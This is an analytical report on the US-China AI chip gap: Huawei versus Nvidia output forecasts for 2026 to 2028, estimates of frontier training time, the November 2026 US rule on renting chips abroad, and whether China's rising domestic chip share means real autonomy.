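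Nvidia's total for 2028 is uncertain too. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chip will have 256 gigabytes of memory, while earlier reports said 1 terabyte. If memory limits Nvidia's output and each chip needs four times as much, the compute gap shrinks to about 25 times. Nvidia might also sell less than Epoch AI expects. According to Ma, SemiAnalysis warned in November 2026 that demand for Nvidia's chips could fall by 66%. Even if Nvidia's 2028 output were two-thirds lower, Huawei's would be only 3% of it.

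McGuire made his estimate in December 2025 by multiplying assumed chip numbers by each chip's rated performance.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei's chips, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia's chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

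In the median case, the share starts below 3% and falls to 1%. The percentages often quoted from this analysis, 5%, 4% and 2%, are the most favourable to Huawei, but they have also turned out to be more realistic. Huawei shipped about 800,000 chips in 2025, a number McGuire had treated as double the highest public estimate, and Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million for 2026 is halfway between his two cases. His conclusion still holds because Nvidia's chips improved so much faster than Huawei's.

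McGuire adds that China's production of computing power grows linearly while its demand grows exponentially. Production does grow linearly in his own scenario. The number of chips Huawei makes at least doubles each year, but the switch to the weaker Ascend 950 limits the gain in computing power to about 0.7 million H100e a year. Epoch AI is less pessimistic, forecasting that Chinese HBM output will grow about eightfold between 2026 and 2028. McGuire's claim about demand mixes up two meanings of the word. He notes that Nvidia can barely satisfy American buyers and infers that Huawei, with a fraction of the output, can't satisfy Chinese ones. That follows only if Chinese companies want to buy as much as American ones, and their budgets are far smaller.

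IFP estimates that, with no American exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 times as much computing power as China if companies use 8-bit arithmetic. The ratio rises to 49 if they make full use of the 4-bit format, in which Nvidia's B300 is three times as fast as in 8-bit. IFP assumes that Huawei's chips gain no speed from 4-bit arithmetic, which was true of the 910C. But the Ascend 950 is twice as fast in that format, and 950s make up 61% of the computing power in Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production. Accounting for this lowers the 4-bit ratio from 49 to about 30.

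IFP argues that, because of the deficit, any chips the US sells to China would add to the country's computing power without displacing Huawei's chips. The argument depends on how many chips Chinese buyers want to purchase, and it is probably right for 2026, since Huawei can sell nearly everything it makes. If the surplus Bernstein forecasts arrived in 2028, American chips would start to take sales from Chinese ones.

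### Do these comparisons exaggerate the gap?

Epoch AI and McGuire count only Huawei among Chinese designers. In ChinaTalk's estimate of the chip stock, the other Chinese designers have 29% as much computing power as Huawei. Adding the same proportion to Huawei's 2026 output brings the Chinese total to 1.1 million H100e, or 4.9% of Nvidia's output. But the comparison also leaves out Nvidia's American competitors. McGuire estimates that Google's chips alone added 34% to Nvidia's computing power in 2025, while Cambricon's would have added 12% to Huawei's. Including the other designers in both countries would probably widen the gap slightly.

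Nvidia also sells worldwide, so its output overstates what American companies get. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American cloud companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. If American buyers took 70% of Nvidia's output in 2026, they would get about 16 million H100e. Huawei's total would equal 5.5% of that, compared with 3.8% of Nvidia's full output. Adding Google's chips to the American side and the smaller designers to the Chinese side gives 4.7%. All of these corrections give a figure between 4% and 6%.

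China compares better with other countries on the computing power it already has than on one year's production. Chinese companies owned about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI figures quoted by Chip Briefing. Their holdings nearly quintupled, but their share of the world total fell to just over 5%. Google alone had about 5 million H100e. These figures exclude smuggled and rented chips. Including ChinaTalk's estimates for both, Chinese companies could use about 14% of the world's computing power.

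According to AllMind's summary of its research, Bernstein similarly estimates that China has about 5 zettaflops of AI computing power, a seventh of the US total of about 35. (A zettaflop is a billion trillion operations per second.) Bernstein thinks China could catch up by 2035, seven years after the surplus it forecasts for 2028. The firm evidently distinguishes meeting Chinese demand from matching the US.

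A stronger reason to doubt the deficit is that much inference may not need HBM. Huawei's 950PR doesn't use it, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 of these chips in 2026, with a combined computing power of 379,000 H100e. That is nearly 90% of the 431,000 H100e that ChinaTalk estimates China needs to have installed for all its current inference. The proportion is about the same for memory bandwidth. So one year's production of a chip without HBM could, on paper, handle most of China's current inference.

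In practice it would handle less, because the 950PR suits prefill better than decode and Huawei's software wastes some of the chip's speed. Inference is also growing quickly. Epoch AI adds that Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no further chips of this kind, though a severe memory shortage could change those plans. Better model designs might reduce the need for fast memory, but they would also help Nvidia's customers.

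Non-HBM chips do little to close the gap with Nvidia. If every Ascend is counted at its full memory bandwidth, Huawei's 2026 output equals about 1.15 million H100s, and Nvidia's equals about 21 million. Huawei's share is 5% to 6% by this measure, slightly higher than its 4% share by arithmetic performance. Chips like the 950PR could help Chinese suppliers fill Chinese companies' orders, but those suppliers would remain far behind American ones.

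### Can both forecasts for 2028 come true?

If Chinese suppliers delivered $91 billion of chips in 2028 at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, they would ship 4.6 million chips. If each were as fast as Huawei's planned Ascend 960, which doubles the 950's performance, the chips would total about 4.6 million H100e. China would then have its surplus, but its output would be only about 5% of Nvidia's.

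But the forecasts differ on how many chips China can make. Epoch AI assumes that in 2028 Huawei will get 65% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, which it estimates at a tenth of CXMT's output. If Huawei's supply is enough for just under 1 million H100 equivalents, all Chinese chip designers together could make about 1.4 million from Chinese HBM that year.

At $20,000 per H100e, those chips would sell for about $29 billion, less than a third of Bernstein's figure. The other $62 billion would have to come from chips without HBM, smuggled memory, higher prices or much more Chinese HBM than Epoch AI expects.

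Bernstein's forecast relies on China solving its manufacturing problems. Zuhair reports in *China’s AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand* that the firm expects suppliers to overcome all the constraints, including the shortage of HBM, and that Huawei plans to add its own factories. Epoch AI, by contrast, assumes that HBM will remain the limit on chip production through 2028.

A more recent forecast supports Epoch AI's assumption. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs estimated that CXMT could supply about 40% of China's HBM demand by 2028, as Financial News (2026) reported. Even with XMC's output, Chinese memory makers would cover less than half of that demand. Chinese suppliers could then reach $91 billion only by selling very large numbers of chips without HBM or by obtaining foreign memory despite the export controls. A shortage that narrows by 2028 therefore seems more likely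 than a surplus.

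## What does the chip gap mean for training frontier models in China?

In theory, 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips would take about 17 months to finish a large training run. The same number of Nvidia's H100s would take five to ten months, and B300s about two. Huawei has trained large models on its own chips, but its published runs used at most about 8,000 chips. Developers probably trained the leading Chinese models of 2026 mainly on Nvidia hardware. Those models are months behind the best American ones, a smaller gap than the three to four years between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's.

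### How long a training run takes

The basic formula is:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × rated speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed used for the model's own calculations. It excludes time the chip spends waiting for data or repeating a calculation because it had no room to store the result.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, with two to run the model and four to work out how the weight should change. Huawei's Pangu Ultra, a 2025 model with 135 billion weights, was trained on 13.2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 10²⁵ operations.

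American labs don't disclose how much computation they use to train their best models. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the largest American runs at about 100,000 GPUs, at xAI's site in Memphis. If those were H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, they performed about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Clusters have grown, so 10²⁷ operations is a reasonable round number for a large run in 2026, though the largest may be several times bigger.

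| 100,000 chips | Number format | Rated speed, trillion operations per second | Utilisation | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 16-bit | 752 | 30% | 513 days |
| Ascend 950DT | 8-bit | 1,000 | 30% | 386 days |
| H100 | 16-bit | 989 | 40% | 293 days |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1,979 | 40% | 146 days |
| B300 | 8-bit | 4,500 | 40% | 64 days |

At 30% utilization, 100,000 910C chips, each with a peak speed of 752 trillion operations per second, would together perform 2.26 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would take them 44 million seconds, or 513 days.

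The 30% for Ascends is close to what two teams have achieved with mixture-of-experts models, while the 40% for Nvidia is an assumption. The 8-bit rows are somewhat optimistic because 8-bit training usually reaches a smaller fraction of the rated speed than 16-bit training. The H100 finishes 1.75 times as fast as the 910C when both train in 16-bit, and 3.5 times as fast if the developer can use FP8 on the H100, which the 910C doesn't support.

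### Why more chips don't fully make up for weaker ones

Few labs would let a training run last 17 months, because rivals would release better models before it finished. To finish in 100 days at the same utilisation, a lab would need 513,000 910Cs or 64,000 B300s. Huawei has made only about 650,000 910Cs since early 2024, and those are divided among many companies.

Utilisation also tends to fall as a cluster grows. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), a paper by Huawei's Pangu team, shows one reason. The team cut the model into eight stages and put each on a different group of chips, like an assembly line. At the start of each training step the later stages have nothing to do yet, and at the end the early stages have already finished. The idle fraction is

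(*p* − 1) / (*p* − 1 + *n*)

where *p* is the number of stages and *n* is the number of small batches that pass down the line in each step. Huawei ran 128 copies of the line and divided 2,048 pieces of text among them, so *n* was 16 and the chips would have been idle 30% of the time. Splitting each stage into six interleaved parts reduced this to 6.8%.

If Huawei had doubled the cluster to 256 copies of the model, each copy would have had only eight batches per step. The idle fraction would then have been 47%, or 13% with interleaving. Using more text in each step would keep the chips busy, but beyond a certain point larger steps add computation and improve the model only slightly more.

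Weaker chips also tend to have less memory. In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the chips store each weight along with several numbers used to adjust it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, so a single copy takes about 26 terabytes. That fills the memory of two hundred 910Cs or 89 B300s, not counting intermediate results. Spreading the model over more chips requires more communication between them.

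Larger clusters also lose more time to chip failures. If each chip fails once every five years, as in the earlier example, one of the 64,000 B300s would fail every 41 minutes and one of the 513,000 910Cs every five minutes. The chips in a training run usually work in step, so a single failure can stop all of them until the operator reloads a saved copy of the model. If each stop lasted two minutes, the B300s would lose about 5% of their time and the 910Cs about 28%. Spare chips and software that isolates faults can reduce the loss.

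Not counting cooling or networks, the 910Cs would draw about 360 megawatts by Blablová and Rahman's power ratings, compared with 77 megawatts for the B300s. The 910Cs' draw is roughly a third of a large nuclear reactor's output. China could supply that much power, so electricity would mainly add to the cost of training rather than prevent it.

Good software can recover much of the lost speed. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes how a team further trained V4-Pro on a system of 910Cs. An open-source recipe reached only 11.67% utilisation. The team raised this to 34.22% by changing how it divided the work and rewriting the slowest routines, which made the same chips nearly three times as fast.

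In the team's measurements, the chips spent 52% of their working time on communication, mostly combining partial results and passing data between pipeline stages. Traffic between the model's experts, which Huawei's large, fast network should handle well, accounted for only about a seventh of communication time. V4's method for picking out the relevant parts of a long text took about a quarter of the calculation time, but left the arithmetic units mostly idle while the chip looked up and moved data.

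### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

Until recently, very few developers tried to train models on Chinese hardware. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 used Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, in January 2024.

| Model | Chips | Cluster | Utilisation | Outcome |
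|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei, 2025) | Ascend | 8,192 | Over 52% | Completed |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei, 2025) | Ascend | About 6,000 | 30% | Completed |
| R2 (DeepSeek, 2025) | Ascend | Not published | Not published | No successful run |
| Qianfan-VL (Baidu, 2025) | Kunlun P800 | Over 5,000 | Not published | Completed further training |
| Ling (Ant Group, 2025) | Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon | Not published | Not published | Completed |
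| V4-Pro (Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, 2026) | Ascend 910C | Not published | 34% | Completed further training |

Pangu Ultra is the best result for Huawei's hardware. Each chip had 64 gigabytes of memory, the same as the 910B. At the 910B's rated speed, the training formula gives a run of 73 to 104 days. The team saw none of the sudden jumps in error that can ruin a long run. In Huawei's own tests, the model beat Meta's much larger Llama 405B on most tasks and scored about the same as DeepSeek's R1 on reasoning.

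However, the Pangu Ultra run took only about 1% of the operations in the example above, and the model is dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every token. Dense models are easier to train efficiently because each chip's work is predictable. In a mixture-of-experts model, different tokens need different experts, so some chips get more work than others and data has to travel between them.

Huawei's utilisation was much lower with a mixture-of-experts model. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a model with 718 billion weights, for which utilisation rose from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips to 30% on about 6,000. Huawei achieved this by handling traffic within servers and between them separately, moving data temporarily into the servers' main memory, and shifting experts between chips as the load changed. The cluster could then process 1.46 million tokens per second. At that rate, training on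 13.2 trillion tokens would take about 105 days, compared with 250 days on the original set-up.

The team had also simulated about 10,000 model designs and picked one that ran well on Ascends. A developer who starts with a design made for Nvidia's chips would probably get a lower figure, as the 11.67% for V4-Pro suggests.

According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, which summarises a Financial Times story, Chinese regulators encouraged DeepSeek to switch to Huawei's Ascend chips after it released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run for R2 on them, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. The engineers had more success using Ascends for inference. Some Western analysts blamed the training failure on unstable chips and slow links between them, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, while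 Ritwik Gupta of the University of California, Berkeley pointed to weaker software.

DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips is compatible with Huawei's own successes. Huawei knew its chips and software thoroughly and could change the model to suit them, while DeepSeek was moving its work from a platform it had used for years. The two cases suggest that training on Ascends was possible in 2025, but that even a very skilled outside team could fail at it.

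The Baidu and Ant Group cases come from Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025). Baidu continued training an existing model, which takes far fewer operations than training one from scratch, and Ant's cluster included Nvidia chips. Neither case therefore shows that a lab can train a frontier model from scratch on Chinese chips alone.

Zhipu AI (Z.AI) is harder to judge. An earlier Hugging Face survey found that the company's published documents mention training on Ascend chips, but this alone doesn't show how large the runs were or whether they included its flagship models.

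### What trained the leading models of 2026?

Training a frontier model has two main phases. In pre-training, the model learns from trillions of tokens of text, and in post-training, developers improve its behaviour and reasoning with much less data. News stories often describe a model as "trained on" a chip when the developer used the chip only for post-training, or only adapted the finished model to run on it.

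That may explain the conflicting accounts of DeepSeek's V4, released as a preview on 24 April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascends to train the model, and Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 avoided Nvidia's supply chain entirely. But an unnamed senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained it in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips. Reuters couldn't learn how the official knew.

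eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) describes what DeepSeek's technical report contains, and the claim there is narrower. DeepSeek verified its method of spreading experts over many chips on both Nvidia GPUs and Ascends. A company can do that without pre-training a model on both.

DeepSeek probably did most of V4's pre-training on Nvidia chips, though it could have done some of the model's training on Ascends. It had failed to train R2 on Ascends the year before. Three months after V4's release, the Shenzhen team still described post-training models of this size on this type of hardware as "comparatively underexplored". The open-source recipe the team started from reached less than an eighth of the chips' rated speed.

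The evidence on Kimi K3 is clearer. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released the 2.8-trillion-parameter model in July 2026. According to OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions*, three people familiar with the matter told The Information that Moonshot used Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Tom's Hardware reported that White House official Michael Kratsios claimed Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand. The next model, K4, would be larger and need more of Nvidia's advanced chips.

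Indirect evidence suggests that Zhipu also uses foreign chips for its GLM-5 series. The Shenzhen report lists GLM-5 among projects whose post-training depended on software for Nvidia's or Google's chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that a US rule on renting American chips abroad could delay Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5. The rule would hardly affect Zhipu if it did all its training on Ascend chips in China.

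Chinese chips have a much larger role in inference than in training. V4 could run on Huawei's whole range of Ascend systems from the day of its release, and MiniMax runs its M4 on Huawei's 950DT. This division helps explain how Chinese vendors can have most of the market without supplying most of the chips for frontier training. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, DIGITIMES, July 2026) makes the same distinction.

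Training increasingly involves inference, though. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Generating those attempts is inference, so a lab could run that part on Ascends and keep its Nvidia chips for the rest. Huawei did reinforcement learning for Pangu Ultra on Ascends, using software that tolerates delays between chips.

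### Fewer runs, and a choice between users and training

A lab needs chips for experiments and paying users as well as for the final training run. Suppose a lab has 50,000 H100s and wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, a tenth of the earlier example. Using all its chips, it could finish in 59 days. If half the chips serve users and a quarter run experiments, training on the remaining quarter would take nearly eight months. With the same number of 910Cs, divided the same way and running at 30% utilisation, it would take more than 13 months.

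Running fewer experiments would speed up the full training run but make it riskier. Labs use small trial runs to choose a model's design and settings, and a bad choice can waste months of work on the full model. Huawei's team simulated its 10,000 designs partly to avoid repeating expensive experiments.

ChinaTalk's estimate of demand suggests that China does little training. It puts the country's training work at 298 million H100e-hours a year, or about 4 × 10²⁶ operations at 40% of the H100's 16-bit speed. That total, for all Chinese labs combined, is less than half of what a single 10²⁷-operation training run requires. The true figure is probably higher, because ChinaTalk started from DeepSeek's V3, an unusually economical model. But it would have to be several times higher for more than one or two Chinese labs to be training at that scale.

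ChinaTalk points out that labs need their best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, for training. China may therefore have plenty of computing power for inference but too little to train the next generation of models.

An analyst named Chan told Scientific American that Chinese labs talk about their limited computing power "all the time". ByteDance and Tencent said they planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training, according to Blablová and Rahman. Baidu's chief executive has warned that China has too many language models and urged companies to focus on applications instead. With fewer developers, each would have more chips.

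Moonshot ran into the conflict between training and serving users soon after it released K3. Demand exceeded its capacity, and it put new subscribers on a waiting list. TrendForce noted that users also found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models. Moonshot published the model's weights, so other companies could run it on their own chips. Chan thinks limited computing power makes publishing weights more attractive, because a model can spread even if its developer can't serve everyone. But Moonshot may earn less when customers use another company's servers, which would leave it less money for chips.

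CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one lab to keep up. The arithmetic partly supports this, since all 650,000 910Cs together could finish a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in 79 days at 30% utilisation. But Beijing would have to take the chips from companies that already use them, and the largest cluster in Huawei's two papers had only 8,192 chips. CSIS expects concentrating chips this way to fail once a single run takes millions of them.

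### The rule on remote access

Renting chips abroad has let Chinese labs train on Nvidia hardware that they couldn't legally import. The US Commerce Department's export control bureau announced that a rule of 19 November 2026 would prevent companies from using data centres in other countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

The licence requirement applies once a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 scores 15,832, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres count as one.

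That many chips could repeat the main training run of DeepSeek's V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours, in about five months. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take them more than 50 years. A Chinese lab can therefore still rent chips without a licence for inference, experiments and fairly small models. It could also spread its work over many separate data centres, but it couldn't link them for one large run without exceeding the limit.

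The rule also applies to data centres that already provide more than the limit, which have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The US now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which it considers likely routes to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement.

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times. If computing power alone determined the gap, the training formula would roughly imply that at least half of Moonshot's training capacity is abroad. If two of the six months went on work that more chips couldn't speed up, the overseas share would be at least 60%.

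Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November but missed that date. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' efforts to stop others from copying their models' abilities. The new rule took effect too late to explain much of the delay so far, but the source said the rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three to four times as large.

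These accounts come from unnamed people, and companies may exaggerate the damage from a rule they want to change. Rental prices offer some independent evidence. An index quoted by The Business Times shows that the hourly price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The drop could be due to Chinese customers pulling out or to new supply.

Even at the lower price, a 10²⁷ FLOP training run on rented B300s would cost about $1.1 billion, so a start-up such as Moonshot is limited by money as well as chips.

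### Why do Chinese models trail by months when the chips trail by years?

DeepSeek estimated its V4 model was three to six months behind the best American models. Moonshot said its K3 model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and was competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported in July. Many observers had not expected a Chinese model of that quality for about another six months. Analysts cited by TrendForce thought K3 had cut the gap to weeks.

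These estimates probably understate the Chinese models' lag a little. Developers choose which test results to publish, and Arena.AI's ranking, which put K3 first, is a single benchmark. By 27 November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months. Even that is far shorter than the three to four years between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's.

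Part of the difference is arithmetic. A lab with older chips can use more of them, so its lag in computing power can be shorter than its lag in chips:

lag in years = log(leader's computing power ÷ follower's) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Assuming the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, a lab with a quarter of the leader's computing power is one year behind, and a lab with a tenth is 20 months behind. Something else must explain the rest of the difference, and there are three likely candidates.

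Chinese labs have found ways to train and run models with less computing power. Hugging Face credits DeepSeek with a method that reduces the memory a model needs for earlier text and another that reduces the computing power needed for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek spent less than $300,000 on post-training R1, although that excludes the cost of the V3 model underneath it. These methods would still work if China lost all foreign chips. But DeepSeek published them, so American labs can use them too, in much larger training runs. Finding new methods also takes experiments, which need chips.

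China's chip industry may be years behind, but its best labs haven't had to rely on it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, and Moonshot used Nvidia Blackwells for K3. The Chinese models that trail the frontier by months were trained largely on Nvidia's chips, not Huawei's, so their short lag isn't strong evidence against a longer one in chips.

If foreign supply ended, Chinese companies would lose access to rented chips first. Chips already in China would keep working for years but fall further behind with each new American generation. Several big companies have each received about 10,000 H200s. That many could do about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, or 7% of the large run in the example.

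In distillation, a developer trains a model on answers from a more capable one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese documents, found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated forms of distillation to make up for their limited access to chips. Distillation saves some of the trial and error needed to teach a model difficult skills, but it can't replace chips altogether because the developer still has to pre-train a large model first. It also can't start until the American model is available, so it is better for staying close behind American developers than for overtaking them.

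Distillation doesn't depend on chip supply, but American companies can restrict it. OpenAI and Anthropic have strengthened their safeguards, and GLM-5.5's delay suggests the safeguards are having some effect.

Foreign chips are probably the most important of the three for pre-training, and distillation is probably the most important for catching up quickly afterwards. Nobody has measured how much each contributes. Events in late 2026 may not show this either, because the rule on rented chips came while American companies were also tightening their safeguards.

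Without foreign chips, a well-supplied Chinese lab might get 100,000 of Huawei's 950DTs. At 30% utilisation, those chips could do about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, roughly a quarter of the large run in the example. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the lab would be about a year behind in computing power. Efficient methods and distillation could shorten its lag in capability. But this cluster would take nearly a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so few labs could have one this large.

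Slower releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new Chinese model were as close to the American frontier at release as before. If a Chinese lab is three months behind on each release day and American labs improve at a steady pace, a six-month release cycle means its lag grows to nine months before the next model arrives and averages six. With a 12-month cycle, the lag grows to 15 months and averages nine.

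## Does a higher domestic share make China more autonomous?

China is more autonomous in AI chips than it was in 2023, but the rise in its domestic share overstates the change. Roughly half of the rise between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 came from Nvidia shipping fewer chips, which did not increase China's ability to make its own. Beijing has also kept about 600,000 Nvidia H200s in Hong Kong from entering the mainland. Admitting them would have sharply lowered the domestic share, but it would have left Chinese companies with more computing power if the US later cut off their supply.

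### From share to autonomy

Strategic autonomy here means China's ability to keep building and running AI systems without foreign suppliers. A rising domestic share is good evidence of rising autonomy only if four things are true:

1. The share rose because Chinese suppliers delivered more chips.
2. They could make those chips without foreign parts or machines.
3. The chips can do the work that foreign chips did.
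4. There are enough of them.

Many of Huawei's chips contain foreign parts, and all of them depend on imported machines. Chinese chips are much better at inference than at training frontier models, and Chinese buyers want far more chips than Chinese suppliers can deliver.

China has still made progress toward autonomy. Huawei's 2025 chips depended on foreign high-bandwidth memory, while Epoch AI's estimates imply that 800,000 to a million of its 2026 chips will have both Chinese logic and Chinese memory. The domestic share is a poor guide to that progress because it is a ratio and doesn't measure how many chips China could build if foreign supplies were cut off.

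The table compares 2026 as it seems to have gone with a scenario in which Beijing let the H200s in. It counts only H200s and Huawei's expected output, in H100-equivalents (H100e).

| | H200s kept out | H200s let in |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output | 880,000 | 880,000 |
| H200s delivered | 100,000 | 700,000 |
| Total added in the year | 980,000 | 1.58 million |
| Domestic share | 90% | 56% |
| Huawei's output with Chinese logic and memory | 500,000 | 500,000 |

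Letting the H200s in lowers the domestic share by 34 points, but Huawei could make just as much after a cut-off. Chinese companies also end the year with 60% more new computing power, and the H200s they already have would keep working.

A better argument that a higher domestic share makes China more autonomous is that companies using fewer American chips have less to rebuild if the supply stops. Washington also gains less by threatening to stop it. By refusing H200s, Beijing cuts off part of the supply itself, while it can still reverse the decision.

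### Splitting the rise in two

Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments fell 44%, according to IDC. Huawei's rose from about 307,000 to 572,000, based on the 86% growth rate in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor blog's summary of the IDC data. TechNode reports that nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers IDC tracks shipped more than they had a year earlier.

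For every Nvidia chip, other vendors shipped 0.57 chips in the first half of 2025 and 1.96 a year later, a 3.4-fold increase. This is the product of two changes:

3.4 = 1.9 (growth in other vendors' shipments) × 1.8 (decline in Nvidia's)

Growth therefore contributed slightly more than decline. Changing one at a time gives a similar answer.

| | Nvidia | All other vendors | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
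| First half of 2025 | 1.21 million | 0.69 million | 64% |
| First half of 2026 | 0.68 million | 1.33 million | 34% |
| If Nvidia's shipments had not fallen | 1.21 million | 1.33 million | 48% |
| If only Nvidia's shipments had changed | 0.68 million | 0.69 million | 50% |

The other vendors include AMD. If AMD sold 80,000 chips in each period, the domestic share rose from 32% to 62%, and would have reached 49% if foreign shipments had held steady.

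Recently, Nvidia's decline has raised the domestic share more than Chinese growth has. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Chinese shipments grew by about 20%, while foreign shipments fell by about 30%. On these rough numbers, the fall in foreign shipments accounts for nearly two-thirds of the latest rise in the domestic share.

The 48% figure is based on the assumption that Chinese vendors would have sold just as many chips against a stronger Nvidia. That is doubtful, because buyers would have needed enough money, buildings and electricity for 2.54 million chips, 27% more than they got. Some buyers would have chosen Nvidia cards instead of Chinese ones. The answer depends on how many of the roughly 530,000 missing Nvidia cards other vendors replaced.

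| Missing Nvidia cards replaced by other vendors' chips | Nvidia's share if its shipments had not fallen |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| A quarter | 50% |
| Half | 53% |
| All | 60% |

The low end is more likely. Chinese vendors raised their prices in 2026 and could sell nearly everything they made, so they probably had few chips to spare as replacements. Bernstein's July 2025 model also implied that other suppliers would replace only a quarter of the H20 sales lost to the ban.

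The two causes also overlap. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes Nvidia's difficulties to Washington's restrictions, Beijing's promotion of Chinese chips, and a requirement that Chinese companies get approval to import even the Nvidia chips that US rules allow. Beijing's policy thus raises Huawei's sales and lowers Nvidia's.

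### How Beijing steers buyers

Beijing gives much of its guidance to companies privately, so most of what outsiders know comes from press reports. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. In December the Financial Times reported that the government had added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon to an official procurement list. Some cities have set their own targets. Shanghai's is to have more than 70% of its AI computing power under domestic control by 2027.

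Rules that require buyers to use Chinese chips guarantee Chinese vendors a market, but don't by themselves increase the supply. If Huawei has already sold all its output, a rule for state data centres mainly changes who gets the chips, and a private company that would have bought them has to look elsewhere. The domestic share across China rises only if the rule also keeps foreign chips out.

The government also subsidises electricity for data centres that use domestic chips, which MERICS notes are less energy-efficient than foreign ones. The subsidy probably has a modest effect on what companies buy. A 910C running continuously for five years would use about $2,500 of electricity, assuming 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and excluding cooling. Halving that bill would save about $1,200, or 9% of the $13,500 that Huawei's average chip seems to have cost in 2025.

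Import approvals are much more powerful, because they can remove a foreign chip from the market. By December 2025, according to IFP, Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another Nvidia product weakened to meet US rules. Beijing has handled the H200 more selectively.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

After President Trump agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, American chipmakers asked for permission to sell 3.4 million chips, and the US approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). At $25,000 each, the approved chips would cost about $22 billion, nearly as much as Bernstein expected the whole Chinese market to spend in 2026.

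The approvals covered AMD's MI325X as well as the H200. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists allotments of 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The total of 879,868 is within the earlier estimates of 750,000 to a million, but the chips were spread much less evenly than those estimates assumed.

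On 11 May 2026, official records still listed the chips as "approved, not shipped". Two months later, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers had licences but deliveries were negligible.

By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle to importing Nvidia's chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a July report in The Information that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. According to that report, the total was perhaps fewer than 200,000, and the government wanted the companies to favour Chinese chips for inference.

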